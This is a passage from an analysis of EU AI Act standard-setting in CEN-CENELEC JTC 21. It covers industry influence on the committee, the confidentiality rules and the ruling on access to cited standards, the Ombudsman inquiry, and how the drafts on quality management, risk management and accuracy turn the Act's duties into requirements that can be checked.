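The money is spread thinly. ETUC, for example, has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for all its standards work, and between 14 and 17 experts on technical committees. If its whole grant went to those 3.6 posts, it would come to roughly €100,000 per post, with nothing left for travel or outside experts. A large technology company could assign more people than that to AI standards alone.

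These posts give their holders more influence than their budgets suggest. SBS leads Working Group 2, which is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the ten areas in the Commission's order. SBS and ETUC also initiated the inclusiveness task group in January 2023, and the group has since proposed measures to widen participation. Civil society is better represented on JTC 21 than in most standards work. The Commission says clearly more experts from societal organisations are involved than for other safety laws, and Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

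### Whether membership changes the text

Working groups look for consensus, so a company can influence the text without a majority of the seats if its people attend, write and object. It helps to have them in several national bodies, and a firm with offices in several countries can join the body in each. One long-standing expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from one company defend each other's comments while representing different countries.

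Companies can gain an advantage at the start of drafting. According to Shrishak, a longtime participant in standards work, drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it and make it the starting point for everyone else. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

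Employees of some companies also hold senior positions in national delegations. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three delegations, including the Irish one, and the February 2024 plenary met in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue and that the next plenary was at a university in Bath. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position and may not depart from it. One JTC 21 expert said the influence is subtler than that, because a delegate can abstain in a way that prompts others to object.

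The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission found unsuitable for Article 17, the Act's quality management duty. An expert who worked on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for that duty. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard was also the editor of the matching project in JTC 21. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The experts eventually agreed to go through the subject line by line, following international standards where they could and departing from them where the Act required it.

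The large companies did not get their way on the main point, as JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard, EN 18286, to cover the Act's quality management duty. ISO/IEC 42001 went out for comment as an ordinary European standard, and ETUC noted that it does not meet all of the Act's quality management requirements. Some interviewees suspected companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at international level, but offered no proof.

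International standards are probably a stronger channel of influence than seats on JTC 21. On the committee's progress chart, more than a third of the standards under development were highly similar to ISO and IEC texts. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies. ANEC, ETUC and the other two EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO. By the time an international text reaches JTC 21, others have settled its structure and vocabulary, and a small organisation has to spend its limited time undoing choices it had no part in.

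Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews are good evidence of how companies behave in meetings but much weaker evidence of what they achieved. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and many of its sources were anonymous. It printed no draft text, so readers cannot compare what a company submitted with the clause that resulted.

For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts about drafting and negotiation. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part and were often frustrated. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw as involved in the process. They argue that well-resourced companies can steer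 technical standards towards their commercial interests, and they want the Commission to take charge of drafting where a standard is politically contested.

Gornet also offers an explanation for weak standards that does not depend on lobbying. She found that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. She warned that the trustworthiness framework might largely repeat existing ethical principles and the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised similar doubts in 2023, concluding that standards were unlikely to answer the legal and political questions the Act leaves open.

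Clauses are probably vague both because of lobbying and because the questions are hard. Hallensleben said that many stakeholders preferred standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. More civil society experts should help where lobbying is the cause, but a committee of academics and campaigners would also find it hard to say how much bias is acceptable in a recruitment tool, and might well resort to general language too.

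The Commission acts as a counterweight that a count of committee seats leaves out. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, studied how the EU controls private standards bodies, using documents, public events and ten research interviews. They found that the Commission had intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, with officials taking an active part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Most of their sources would speak only off the record, which makes individual claims hard to check, but the Commission itself says it has been involved much more than usual. Its officials do not draft the standards, but they can tell a working group that a text will never be cited, a threat no company on the committee can make.

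There is fairly good evidence that large companies have affected the pace of the work and the material it started from, but much less evidence that they have weakened the requirements in the finished standards. In the one clear test, on quality management, the outcome went against them.

### The case for having AI providers in the room

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defended a large industry presence. It argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience, and that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part.

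The argument about expertise is strong because someone who has never tested a diagnostic system for robustness will struggle to write the test, and much of that experience is in companies. At the Copenhagen plenary, the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Excluding industry experts would make that shortage worse. Companies also have different interests. A small European firm that wants to know exactly what to do may prefer a strict, clear clause to a loose one that only a large legal department can interpret.

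The standards affect people who don't use them, such as a job applicant rejected by a company's AI system. In most product sectors, the manufacturer's customers can at least choose what to buy. Many people assessed by high-risk AI systems have no such choice, and they depend on a handful of experts from bodies such as ETUC and Equinet to represent their interests.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but not to milder rules. For example, when JTC 21's convenors judge whether a working group has reached consensus, they could count all the experts from one company as one, however many national bodies appointed them. The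 company would keep its experts, but agreement among them would no longer look like agreement between countries.

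## How outsiders can see and challenge the work

Outsiders can follow the AI standards at the start and end of the process but see little in between. CEN and CENELEC announce each project, open the finished draft for comment and sell the result through their national members. They do not release the working drafts, the minutes or the names of the experts' employers, so someone who suspects that experts from several countries all work for one company has no official record to check.

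### What anyone can obtain

| Material | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|
| Work programme | Free on the standards bodies' websites |
| JTC 21's website and newsletter | Free |
| CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations and code of conduct | Free |
| Draft at public enquiry | Open for comment through national standards bodies |
| Finished standard | On sale from national standards bodies |
| Cited standard | On sale, or free on request from the Commission |
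| Earlier drafts and experts' contributions | Closed |
| Agendas and minutes | Closed |
| Experts' employers | Closed |

Regulation 1025/2012 requires the standards bodies to publish their work programme. They also report to the Commission every year. CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission* is public and has a chapter on the transparency of standards. Online catalogues add short descriptions of individual documents. For example, iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* page lists a document on bias in AI-aided decisions, but does not show which tests or limits it contains.

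ETUC coordinates the newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers and covers European and international AI standards work and related policy. The November 2025 issue, for example, reported on the Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents. Ongoing projects are confidential, and ETUC refers readers to their national standards body for the content. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more to inform the public about AI than is customary for other standards. That is probably true, but most of this information is about the process, with very little about the text of the standards.

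Outsiders can read a complete draft and try to change it only during the public enquiry. The European Commission cites this stage as a safeguard open to "any stakeholder". However, comments go through the national bodies, whose mirror committees may decide not to pass them on. If a comment does reach JTC 21, its author probably cannot see how the experts dealt with it, because their discussion is in closed working documents. The Commission's checklist for assessing finished standards is public, so people can at least see what the Commission would count as a defect.

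Outsiders have even fewer options once a standard is finished. A charity or a company cannot file a formal objection itself and would have to persuade a member state or the European Parliament to file one.

### The rules that close the rest

Under the main confidentiality rule, section 10.5 of Part 2 of CEN and CENELEC's Internal Regulations, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. The rule applies to every sector and was not written specifically for AI. When drafting, the standards bodies use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so the wording may allow exceptions. In practice, the documents stay confidential, and the surest way to read them is to join a national mirror committee.

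A second rule limits what experts may repeat after a meeting. The chair or convenor presents a code of conduct at the start, which expects experts who use information that is not in the official minutes to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" unless they have prior consent. This protects frank discussion, but the wording covers only what participants disclose about each other. It does not stop experts from naming their own employers or CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of participants.

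Copyright is the third barrier. Experts assign the exploitation rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards. Contributors may keep using their own material as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the joint text, so a company or charity could probably publish the clauses it proposed, and readers could compare them with the finished standard. But it has no duty to publish them, and the most influential companies have the least reason to do so.

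The Commission has given different reasons for this secrecy. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented wider sharing of the minutes. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it relied on the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. These reasons are convincing for some documents but weak for others. Releasing a late draft might reduce sales, because a company could use it instead of buying the standard, but there is no market for the minutes of a working group. Data protection is a good reason to withhold experts' names, but not the number of experts who work for AI companies, which is the figure at issue in the rival membership counts.

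### The toy standards case

The EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, gives people a right to see documents that EU institutions hold. An institution must refuse access if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure.

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, used this law to ask the Commission for four CEN standards. According to the case note *Is it really all about the money*, the Commission had cited them under EU laws on toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused to release them because of CEN's copyright. The non-profits went to the EU's General Court, where they relied on the *James Elliott* ruling that a cited standard forms part of EU law. They lost and appealed to the Court of Justice.

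On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), case C-588/21 P. It held that the four standards were part of EU law because of their legal effect. The principles of the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance therefore created an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards. That interest outweighed the commercial exception, so the Court annulled the Commission's refusal.

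The non-profits had also argued that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection. The Court did not examine this argument because the public interest was enough to decide the case. Both sides claimed the judgment supported their view of the wider system. In a statement published as Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's decision not to follow its Advocate General, the adviser who proposes a solution before the judges rule. She had wanted to exclude copyright for harmonised standards in general. The non-profits' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). They argued that national bodies could no longer sell these documents if the Commission had to provide them for free.

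So far there has been no reset. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC still said that their sales and copyright policy applied to finished standards, subject to the judgment. They are right that the Court left copyright alone, so someone who obtains a standard from the Commission can read it but may not be free to post it online or reprint it. But the right to sell a text is worth less when anyone can ask for a free copy, so the lawyers' concern about income may still prove correct if many people do.

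The judgment's effect on AI standards depends on when the right of access begins. The Commission's position is that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the ruling does not cover drafts or finished standards awaiting citation. This is consistent with the Court's reasoning, which rests on legal effect. The Commission's position is inconvenient for AI companies and their critics, because companies have to decide whether to adopt a standard before it is cited, while campaigners can still press the Commission to refuse it. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not cited any standard for the AI Act, so the judgment did not yet give anyone free access to one.

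The Commission's argument about minutes and agendas is weaker. The Commission says these documents are not part of EU law either, so the ruling creates no overriding interest in releasing them. It concludes that it must refuse access to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. But there may be other public interests in disclosure, such as knowing who shaped rules that affect fundamental rights. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. A court could still rule for or against disclosure.

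### How free access works now

The Official Journal prints only a cited standard's reference, meaning its number and title. Outsiders have to get the full text from a national standards body, which sets its own price, or from the Commission. EU citizens, residents and organisations registered in the EU can request it from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001 without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and may extend this once.

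A 2024 analysis on the law blog Verfassungsblog discusses whether the Court's ruling required the Commission to publish cited standards in full in the Official Journal or only to release them on request. The Commission has accepted that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law and has been granting individual requests. Access on request is much better than a paywall for a researcher who needs one document, but it is less useful to a small company that needs a whole set of related standards and has to keep checking for new versions.

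ISO and IEC have challenged even this limited access. On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to release international standards they own to people who had requested them. On 6 December the two bodies asked the General Court to annul the decision, according to the Official Journal's *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025). In the English notice, *Case T-631/24* (2025), they say the Commission should have consulted them, as third parties, before releasing their documents, but did not. They also say it never assessed whether the overriding public interest extends to international standards "as opposed to Harmonised Standards", or whether disclosure would harm the EU's international relations.

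The complaint about consultation could succeed without settling who may read which standards, because the Commission could consult ISO and IEC and then make the same decision again. The distinction between international and harmonised standards matters more. When CEN adopts an ISO text and the Commission cites it, the text is both an international standard and a harmonised one. Under the Court's reasoning in the toy case, that text has legal effect whoever wrote it, so ISO and IEC's argument looks weak for texts the Commission has cited. It is stronger for ISO documents that a cited standard only refers to.

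This could affect AI standards too, because many of JTC 21's projects closely follow ISO and IEC texts. A European standard may rely on international documents for definitions or test methods, so a reader could get the standard for free and still have to pay for the documents needed to apply it.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory began questioning the Commission in December 2024, while finishing its report on JTC 21, and met officials in January 2025. On 12 May it sent them a legal paper arguing that the rule of law requires transparency and participation in standard-setting. The same day it requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2.

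It complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, before the Commission had answered that request. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their interests and clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission replied to the access request on 28 August, more than three months after receiving it. The responsible department wrote that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly, and that it neither held nor had access to documents showing whom the experts worked for.

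That reply deserved closer legal scrutiny than it got. Five AI Office officials and a few colleagues elsewhere in the Commission can log in to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' online platform. The right of access covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession, and it is debatable whether the Commission possesses minutes that its officials can open on someone else's server. No court has considered the point, because Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider, which is the necessary step before going to court. Collecting the minutes would help the Commission monitor the committee more closely, but it also has an incentive not to collect them, because members of the public could then request them.

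The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. In her opening letter, she singled out the Commission's earlier statement that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's case law, which required "detailed monitoring".

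The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, objecting that the quotation was incomplete because it had also mentioned its power to reject finished standards. It accepted that it has a "central role" before, during and after drafting, a much clearer statement of responsibility than the one the year before. It conceded almost nothing on transparency, describing CEN and CENELEC as private bodies whose rules of procedure are internal matters.

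In her April letter, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work, but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to find out whether the Commission had legal instruments to require more openness and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjects finished standards to meaningful review before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency matters in every procedure for designing measures that play a key role in implementing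 EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made "a series of suggestions", which the summary does not list.

The European Ombudsman's news item two days later used firmer language than the summary. It used the word "ensure" for what she asked the Commission to do about the standards bodies, whereas the summary says only that she encouraged the Commission to encourage them. Neither version is binding, because an Ombudsman cannot order an institution to act. The complainant lost on whether the Commission had behaved improperly but gained official support for its view that the process should be more open.

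The Commission can act on this. It could attach transparency conditions to the grants that help fund CEN and CENELEC. It could also add a publication duty to the next standardisation request, which it may need soon because the current one expires in February 2027. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, but they would be giving up work they have spent years on. A duty in EU law would be more secure, and lawmakers could add one now that the Commission has proposed new rules on standard-setting, as The Brussels Times reported in October 2026.

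### Would expert-group rules exclude AI companies?

Corporate Europe Observatory proposes reforms modelled on the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and new laws. The Commission's main objection was that the conflict-of-interest rules would shut AI providers out of JTC 21.

This objection is much too broad, because the 2016 decision that governs expert groups, C(2016)3301, distinguishes between kinds of members. Its conflict-of-interest rules are for individuals appointed in a personal capacity, who have to act independently and in the public interest. Companies, trade associations, unions and charities can also be members, as organisations, and their interests are on record because nobody expects them to be disinterested. If CEN and CENELEC borrowed the rules, they would have to decide how to treat an engineer appointed by a national body but paid by a company.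 Treating that engineer as the company's representative would be more realistic and would keep the engineer on the committee.

The complaint asked for "transparency and balanced composition rules similar to those governing expert groups", and for consultants to disclose their clients. It did not ask for a ban on conflicts of interest either. The Ombudsman did mention conflicts when she put the proposal to the Commission, which may explain why the Commission concentrated on them. The Commission was far less definite about disclosure, writing only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model "would have to be assessed", and it gave no estimate of that effect. It is hard to see what income the standards bodies would lose by disclosing a list of employers.

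The Commission also argued that expert groups differ in nature from standards committees, because expert groups help it prepare policy. That difference is real, but it strengthens the case for openness in JTC 21. Parliament and the member states can rewrite a legislative proposal based on an expert group's advice. They can object to a harmonised standard as inadequate, but they cannot amend it clause by clause.

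Some of the rules would be easier to transfer than others. CEN and CENELEC could publish experts' employers and meeting agendas with little effort. Full minutes are harder, since people bargain less freely when their competitors and customers can read what they said, but a record of decisions and of the organisations present would avoid most of that problem. A balanced mix of experts would be the hardest to achieve, because no single national body controls the overall membership. Consultants might resist naming their clients, and some would probably leave, but other experts and the public need to know if a consultant who appears independent is working for a company that sells the systems under discussion.

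## How a legal duty becomes a requirement that can be checked

JTC 21 has to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into steps, records and tests that an assessor can check. It has divided the work into seven main standards and several supporting ones. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" a finished one.

| Number | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
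| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework, part 1: logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13, 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness framework, part 2: accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
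| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Supporting: AI system logging | 12 |
| prEN 18281 | Supporting: evaluating computer vision | 15 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Supporting: evaluating language processing | 15 |
| ISO/IEC 4213, second edition | Supporting: measuring performance in classification and similar tasks | 15 |

The list follows the January 2026 working documents named in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The articles for the data, bias and supporting standards are inferred from the subjects of those standards. CEN and CENELEC finished EN 18286 first, and the Commission cited it in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

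Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework may have narrowed since January. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from late May, lists Part 1 simply as "Logging", but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228 from the same month, still uses the longer title.

Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* mentions sources that wrongly put the number of standards much higher, at 40, probably because they count every project on JTC 21's programme. ETUC describes a technical report meant to explain to companies how the standards fit together.

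### Which words create a requirement

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, as Bisconti and Galisai explain. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment. The drafters of prEN 18228 changed "may" to "can", because in a standard the original wording would read as permission to adapt.

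Normative clauses set out what a company must do to claim that it follows the standard. A company can ignore the informative clauses, which give explanations and examples, and still make that claim.

For automatic logging, which Article 12 covers, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could specify what the log has to contain, such as inputs, outputs, the model's version, the data sources it used and any outside tools it called. If JTC 21 put that list in a normative clause with "shall", an assessor could run the system and check the log for each item, but if the list were in an informative annex, a provider could record much less and still claim to follow the standard.

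Annex ZA of prEN 18228 is a table that links the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. The drafters labelled it informative because it adds no requirements, but in the foreword they also call it an integral part of the document. It is the most important page for a lawyer because it determines how far the presumption of conformity extends. Bisconti and Galisai want the mapping to be traceable clause by clause, and warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and invites litigation.

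A standard can also adopt requirements from another document by citing it as a normative reference. The risk management draft cites part 1 of the trustworthiness framework this way, so a provider needs both texts to apply the draft in full.

### Quality management: Article 17 and EN 18286

Article 17 requires a provider to have written policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act, and it lists 13 things they must cover. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 follows that list closely. The table matches some of the items with clause headings from the draft, although the published version may number the clauses differently.

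| What Article 17 requires | Clause in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| A strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance |
| An accountability framework for management and staff | 5.3 Roles, responsibility, and authorities |
| The risk management system described in Article 9 | 8.1 Actions to address risks |
| Procedures for examination, testing and validation | 8.4 Verification and validation |
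| Systems and procedures for data management | 8.5 Data management |
| Monitoring after the system is on the market | 9.4 Post-market monitoring |
| Procedures for reporting serious incidents | 9.5 Reporting serious incidents |

An auditor can check duties like these with documents and interviews. For serious incidents, for example, the auditor can read the reporting procedure, ask who decides whether an incident is serious, and compare the procedure with what staff did the last time something went wrong.

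The European Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in how it treats risk and in what the management system is for.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, usually on an organisation's own objectives. In the Act, risk always concerns harm. For example, a recruitment tool might wrongly reject disabled applicants more often than others, without the applicants ever learning why. The company that sells the tool may face little risk to its business, but the applicants are harmed just as much as if they knew. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, so a careful company could use it to catch this problem. But protecting applicants is a different task from managing the company's own risks, which JTC 21's risk management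 draft expressly excludes as "risk faced by organizations".

The two standards also have different aims. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with policies and objectives that it sets itself. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 explains "quality" as compliance with every requirement the Act places on providers. A provider therefore can't choose an easier objective and show that it met that instead.

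This aim explains much of what the European text adds. The draft requires a provider to identify the legal requirements that apply to it and has separate clauses on suppliers, changes to a system and serious incidents. It also separates the risk that the quality management system will not work properly (clause 6.1) from risks that arise in making the product (clause 8.1). A short clause covers environmental sustainability, a subject that Article 17 does not mention.

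Companies can build on the management systems they already have. One annex maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another maps them to those of ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. A medical device maker that already follows ISO 13485, the quality standard for its sector, can add the new requirements to its existing procedures. A provider can also scale its quality management system to the size of the company, as long as it keeps the rigour the Act demands.

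EN 18286 is about how a company organises its work, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the new standard "changes everything". A provider could follow every procedure and still sell a tool that performs badly for older applicants. Catching that problem depends on the risk, data and accuracy standards that the procedures refer to.

### Risk management: who decides what is acceptable

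Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but it does not specify who decides this. JTC 21's draft standard leaves the decision to the provider, which must set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The draft itself "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, almost word for word.

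For a recruitment tool, the process in the draft would run roughly like this:

1. Management adopts a policy on how to set criteria for acceptable risk, and the provider writes criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk.
2. The provider describes the tool's purpose, the ways in which employers might foreseeably misuse it, and the characteristics that affect risk. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, these include how autonomous and adaptive the system is.
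3. It identifies hazards, such as training data from a company that mostly hired men, and traces how each could harm someone. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares each risk with the criteria and reduces those that are too high. Under Article 9, it should first try to remove the risk through design, then control what is left, and finally inform and train the tool's users.
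5. It tests the tool, evaluates the remaining risks one by one and together, and keeps the results in a risk management file.
6. Once the tool is on sale, it collects information about how the tool performs and repeats steps when necessary.

An assessor can check whether a provider has completed each step, but it is harder to check whether the criteria the provider set in the first step were any good. Lenient criteria are easier to meet, and for a recruitment tool no outside body has to look at the criteria before the tool goes on sale.

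Leaving the decision to the provider still makes sense, because the provider knows the system best and a committee writing for every sector could not list acceptable risks for all of them. The draft also limits the provider's freedom by requiring that the criteria be objective and that the provider take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most competitors have halved an error rate, a market surveillance authority could ask why one provider still considers the old rate acceptable. Setting the criteria before testing also makes it harder to fit them to disappointing results.

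These limits will work only if providers record both their criteria and the reasons for them. JTC 21 has written an annex on the evidence behind the criteria, but it is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

### Harm that has no agreed scale

Engineers can rank physical injuries from a bruise to death and often have accident data to estimate how likely each one is, but there is no comparable scale for harms to fundamental rights. For example, nobody has established how many unfair rejections equal one serious invasion of privacy.

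A lawyer asks whether an interference with a right is justified, while a risk manager asks how likely and how severe it is. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. Others allow limits that have a basis in law and are necessary and proportionate. The legal and risk-based assessments can therefore conflict. If a tool unlawfully discriminates against one applicant in 10,000, that rejection is unlawful even though such cases are rare.

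JTC 21 has tried to combine the two approaches. The main clauses of the risk management draft apply to risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. An annex covers how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for what lawyers call "interferences" with them.

A provider could put this into practice by first ruling out results that would be unlawful however rare. For the remaining risks, it could describe how many people would be affected, what they would lose and whether anyone could put it right. A wrong rejection that a human recruiter reviews within a week is less serious than one the applicant never hears about. The provider could then sort the risks into broad categories, such as minor, serious and unacceptable. Multiplying a severity score of 2 by a likelihood score of 3 would give a number that looks precise but means little, because a 2 is not necessarily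 twice as bad as a 1.

Two providers may still put the same harm in different categories. Asking the people affected would help, since a provider may not realise how much a rejection harms someone. The EN 18286 draft has an annex on consulting these people, including how to estimate the effects on them.

In both drafts, however, the guidance specific to fundamental rights is in informative annexes, so a provider must manage these risks but can ignore the guidance on how to do so. JTC 21 could have required consultation in a normative clause without setting a level of acceptable harm, and an assessor could easily have checked whether the consultation took place.

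### Accuracy and robustness: a threshold or a method

General standards can rarely set an accuracy limit because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Even the choice of measure depends on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should block anything doubtful, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. The shop may accept false alerts if the system catches most thieves.

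Robustness depends on context in the same way. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish the "robustness of what" from the "robustness to what". A provider has to decide which aspect of performance must remain stable, then which disturbances it must withstand. A tool that finds tumours on scans should keep finding them when a hospital uses a different scanner or a lower dose of radiation. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attempts to fool it, but a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not. The type of data and the design of the model also affect which tests are useful.

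To run the test, the provider measures normal performance, introduces the disturbance, measures again and compares the drop with a limit. If the tool finds 98 of 100 tumours with one scanner and 93 with another, it has clearly missed five more, but people may disagree on whether that is acceptable.

Tamponi and colleagues considered the planned standards still too general for providers to know which tests and limits to use. When they wrote their paper, the European bodies had adopted only one international standard on AI robustness, a technical report with a general overview of tests for neural networks.

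A standard can at least prescribe a method for choosing a threshold. In this example, one provider sells a tool that looks for disease on scans, and another sells one that detects cheating in exams, a high-risk use under Annex III. The standard requires each provider to weight every type of error by how much harm it does, test its tool at three settings, and choose the setting with the lowest total harm. The figures are invented, and both tools get the same test results to keep the comparison simple. Of 1,000 cases, 100 are real cases of disease or cheating and 900 are not.

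| Setting | Real cases missed | False alarms | Total harm, scans (a miss counts 50, a false alarm 1) | Total harm, exams (a miss counts 1, a false alarm 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 | 180 | 280 | 902 |
| Middle | 10 | 60 | 560 | 310 |
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 1,510 | 80 |

The scan provider chooses the sensitive setting because it considers a missed disease 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. Its tool finds 98 per cent of real cases but raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of healthy people. The exam provider is more worried about accusing honest students, so it chooses the strict setting. Its tool catches only 70 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags just over 1 per cent of honest students.

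Both providers have followed the method correctly, and the difference between their thresholds is reasonable. But suppose a competitor sells another exam tool with the same test results and decides that a missed cheat counts 3 and a false accusation only 1. The totals become 186, 90 and 100, so the competitor chooses the middle setting, which accuses 60 honest students instead of 10. The two exam tools do the same job, and their settings differ only because their makers disagree about how bad it is to accuse an honest student.

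A standard written for one specific use could narrow this gap. Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards with common methods and more specific ones for particular fields, as do Tamponi and colleagues. For medical tools, Bisconti and Galisai suggest minimum rates for correctly identifying people with a disease and people without it, each tied to how common the disease is.

The share of flagged people who have the disease depends heavily on how common it is. In the example, one patient in ten has the disease, and about 35 per cent of the people flagged at the sensitive setting have it. If only one patient in a hundred had it, the same tool would flag about 10 sick people and 198 healthy ones per 1,000, so fewer than 5 per cent of those flagged would have the disease. A threshold that works in a specialist clinic may therefore be useless for screening the general public.

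Tamponi and colleagues also propose a shared collection of tests and benchmarks to which providers could add new methods. The collection would be easier to update than a standard. But the new methods would be informative, so following them would not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

### The Commission's checklist and the February 2025 review

Before citing a standard, the Commission assesses it against a checklist it has agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It can leave this assessment to outside consultants for other laws, but for the AI Act it relies on its own staff in the AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre. Several of the criteria the Commission describes are hard to apply to AI.

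| Criterion | Why it is difficult for AI |
|---|---|
| The requirements are coherent with EU law | International standards often define risk and other terms differently |
| The wording is clear and leaves no room for arbitrary choices | Providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk |
| Tests are reproducible and suitable, so that someone can verify compliance objectively | The same model can give different answers to the same input |
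| The text avoids interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably | A figure for "appropriate" accuracy comes close to interpreting Article 15 |
| The requirements concern the product, not the company's competence or resources | Article 17 regulates the company itself |

The last criterion suits toys and machines better than it suits the AI Act. The draft of EN 18286 had clauses on resources and competence, and a quality management standard could hardly omit them. Since the Commission later cited EN 18286, it presumably applied this criterion flexibly.

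Harmonised standards may not interpret the law, so JTC 21 cannot decide that "appropriate" in Article 15 means "at least 95 per cent". Merely repeating the word would not help anyone to comply. The drafters can instead specify how to choose, measure and justify an appropriate level, which is another reason why the standards contain more methods than thresholds.

Reproducibility also needs a new definition. A laboratory can make a model give identical answers by fixing its random settings and software versions, but Bisconti and Galisai warn that these conditions often differ from real use. They would instead require the measured results to stay within a stated range. If a provider ran the same test 20 times and got an accuracy between 90.5 and 91.5 per cent, a result of 91 per cent from a second laboratory would confirm the provider's claim, but a result of 87 per cent would not.

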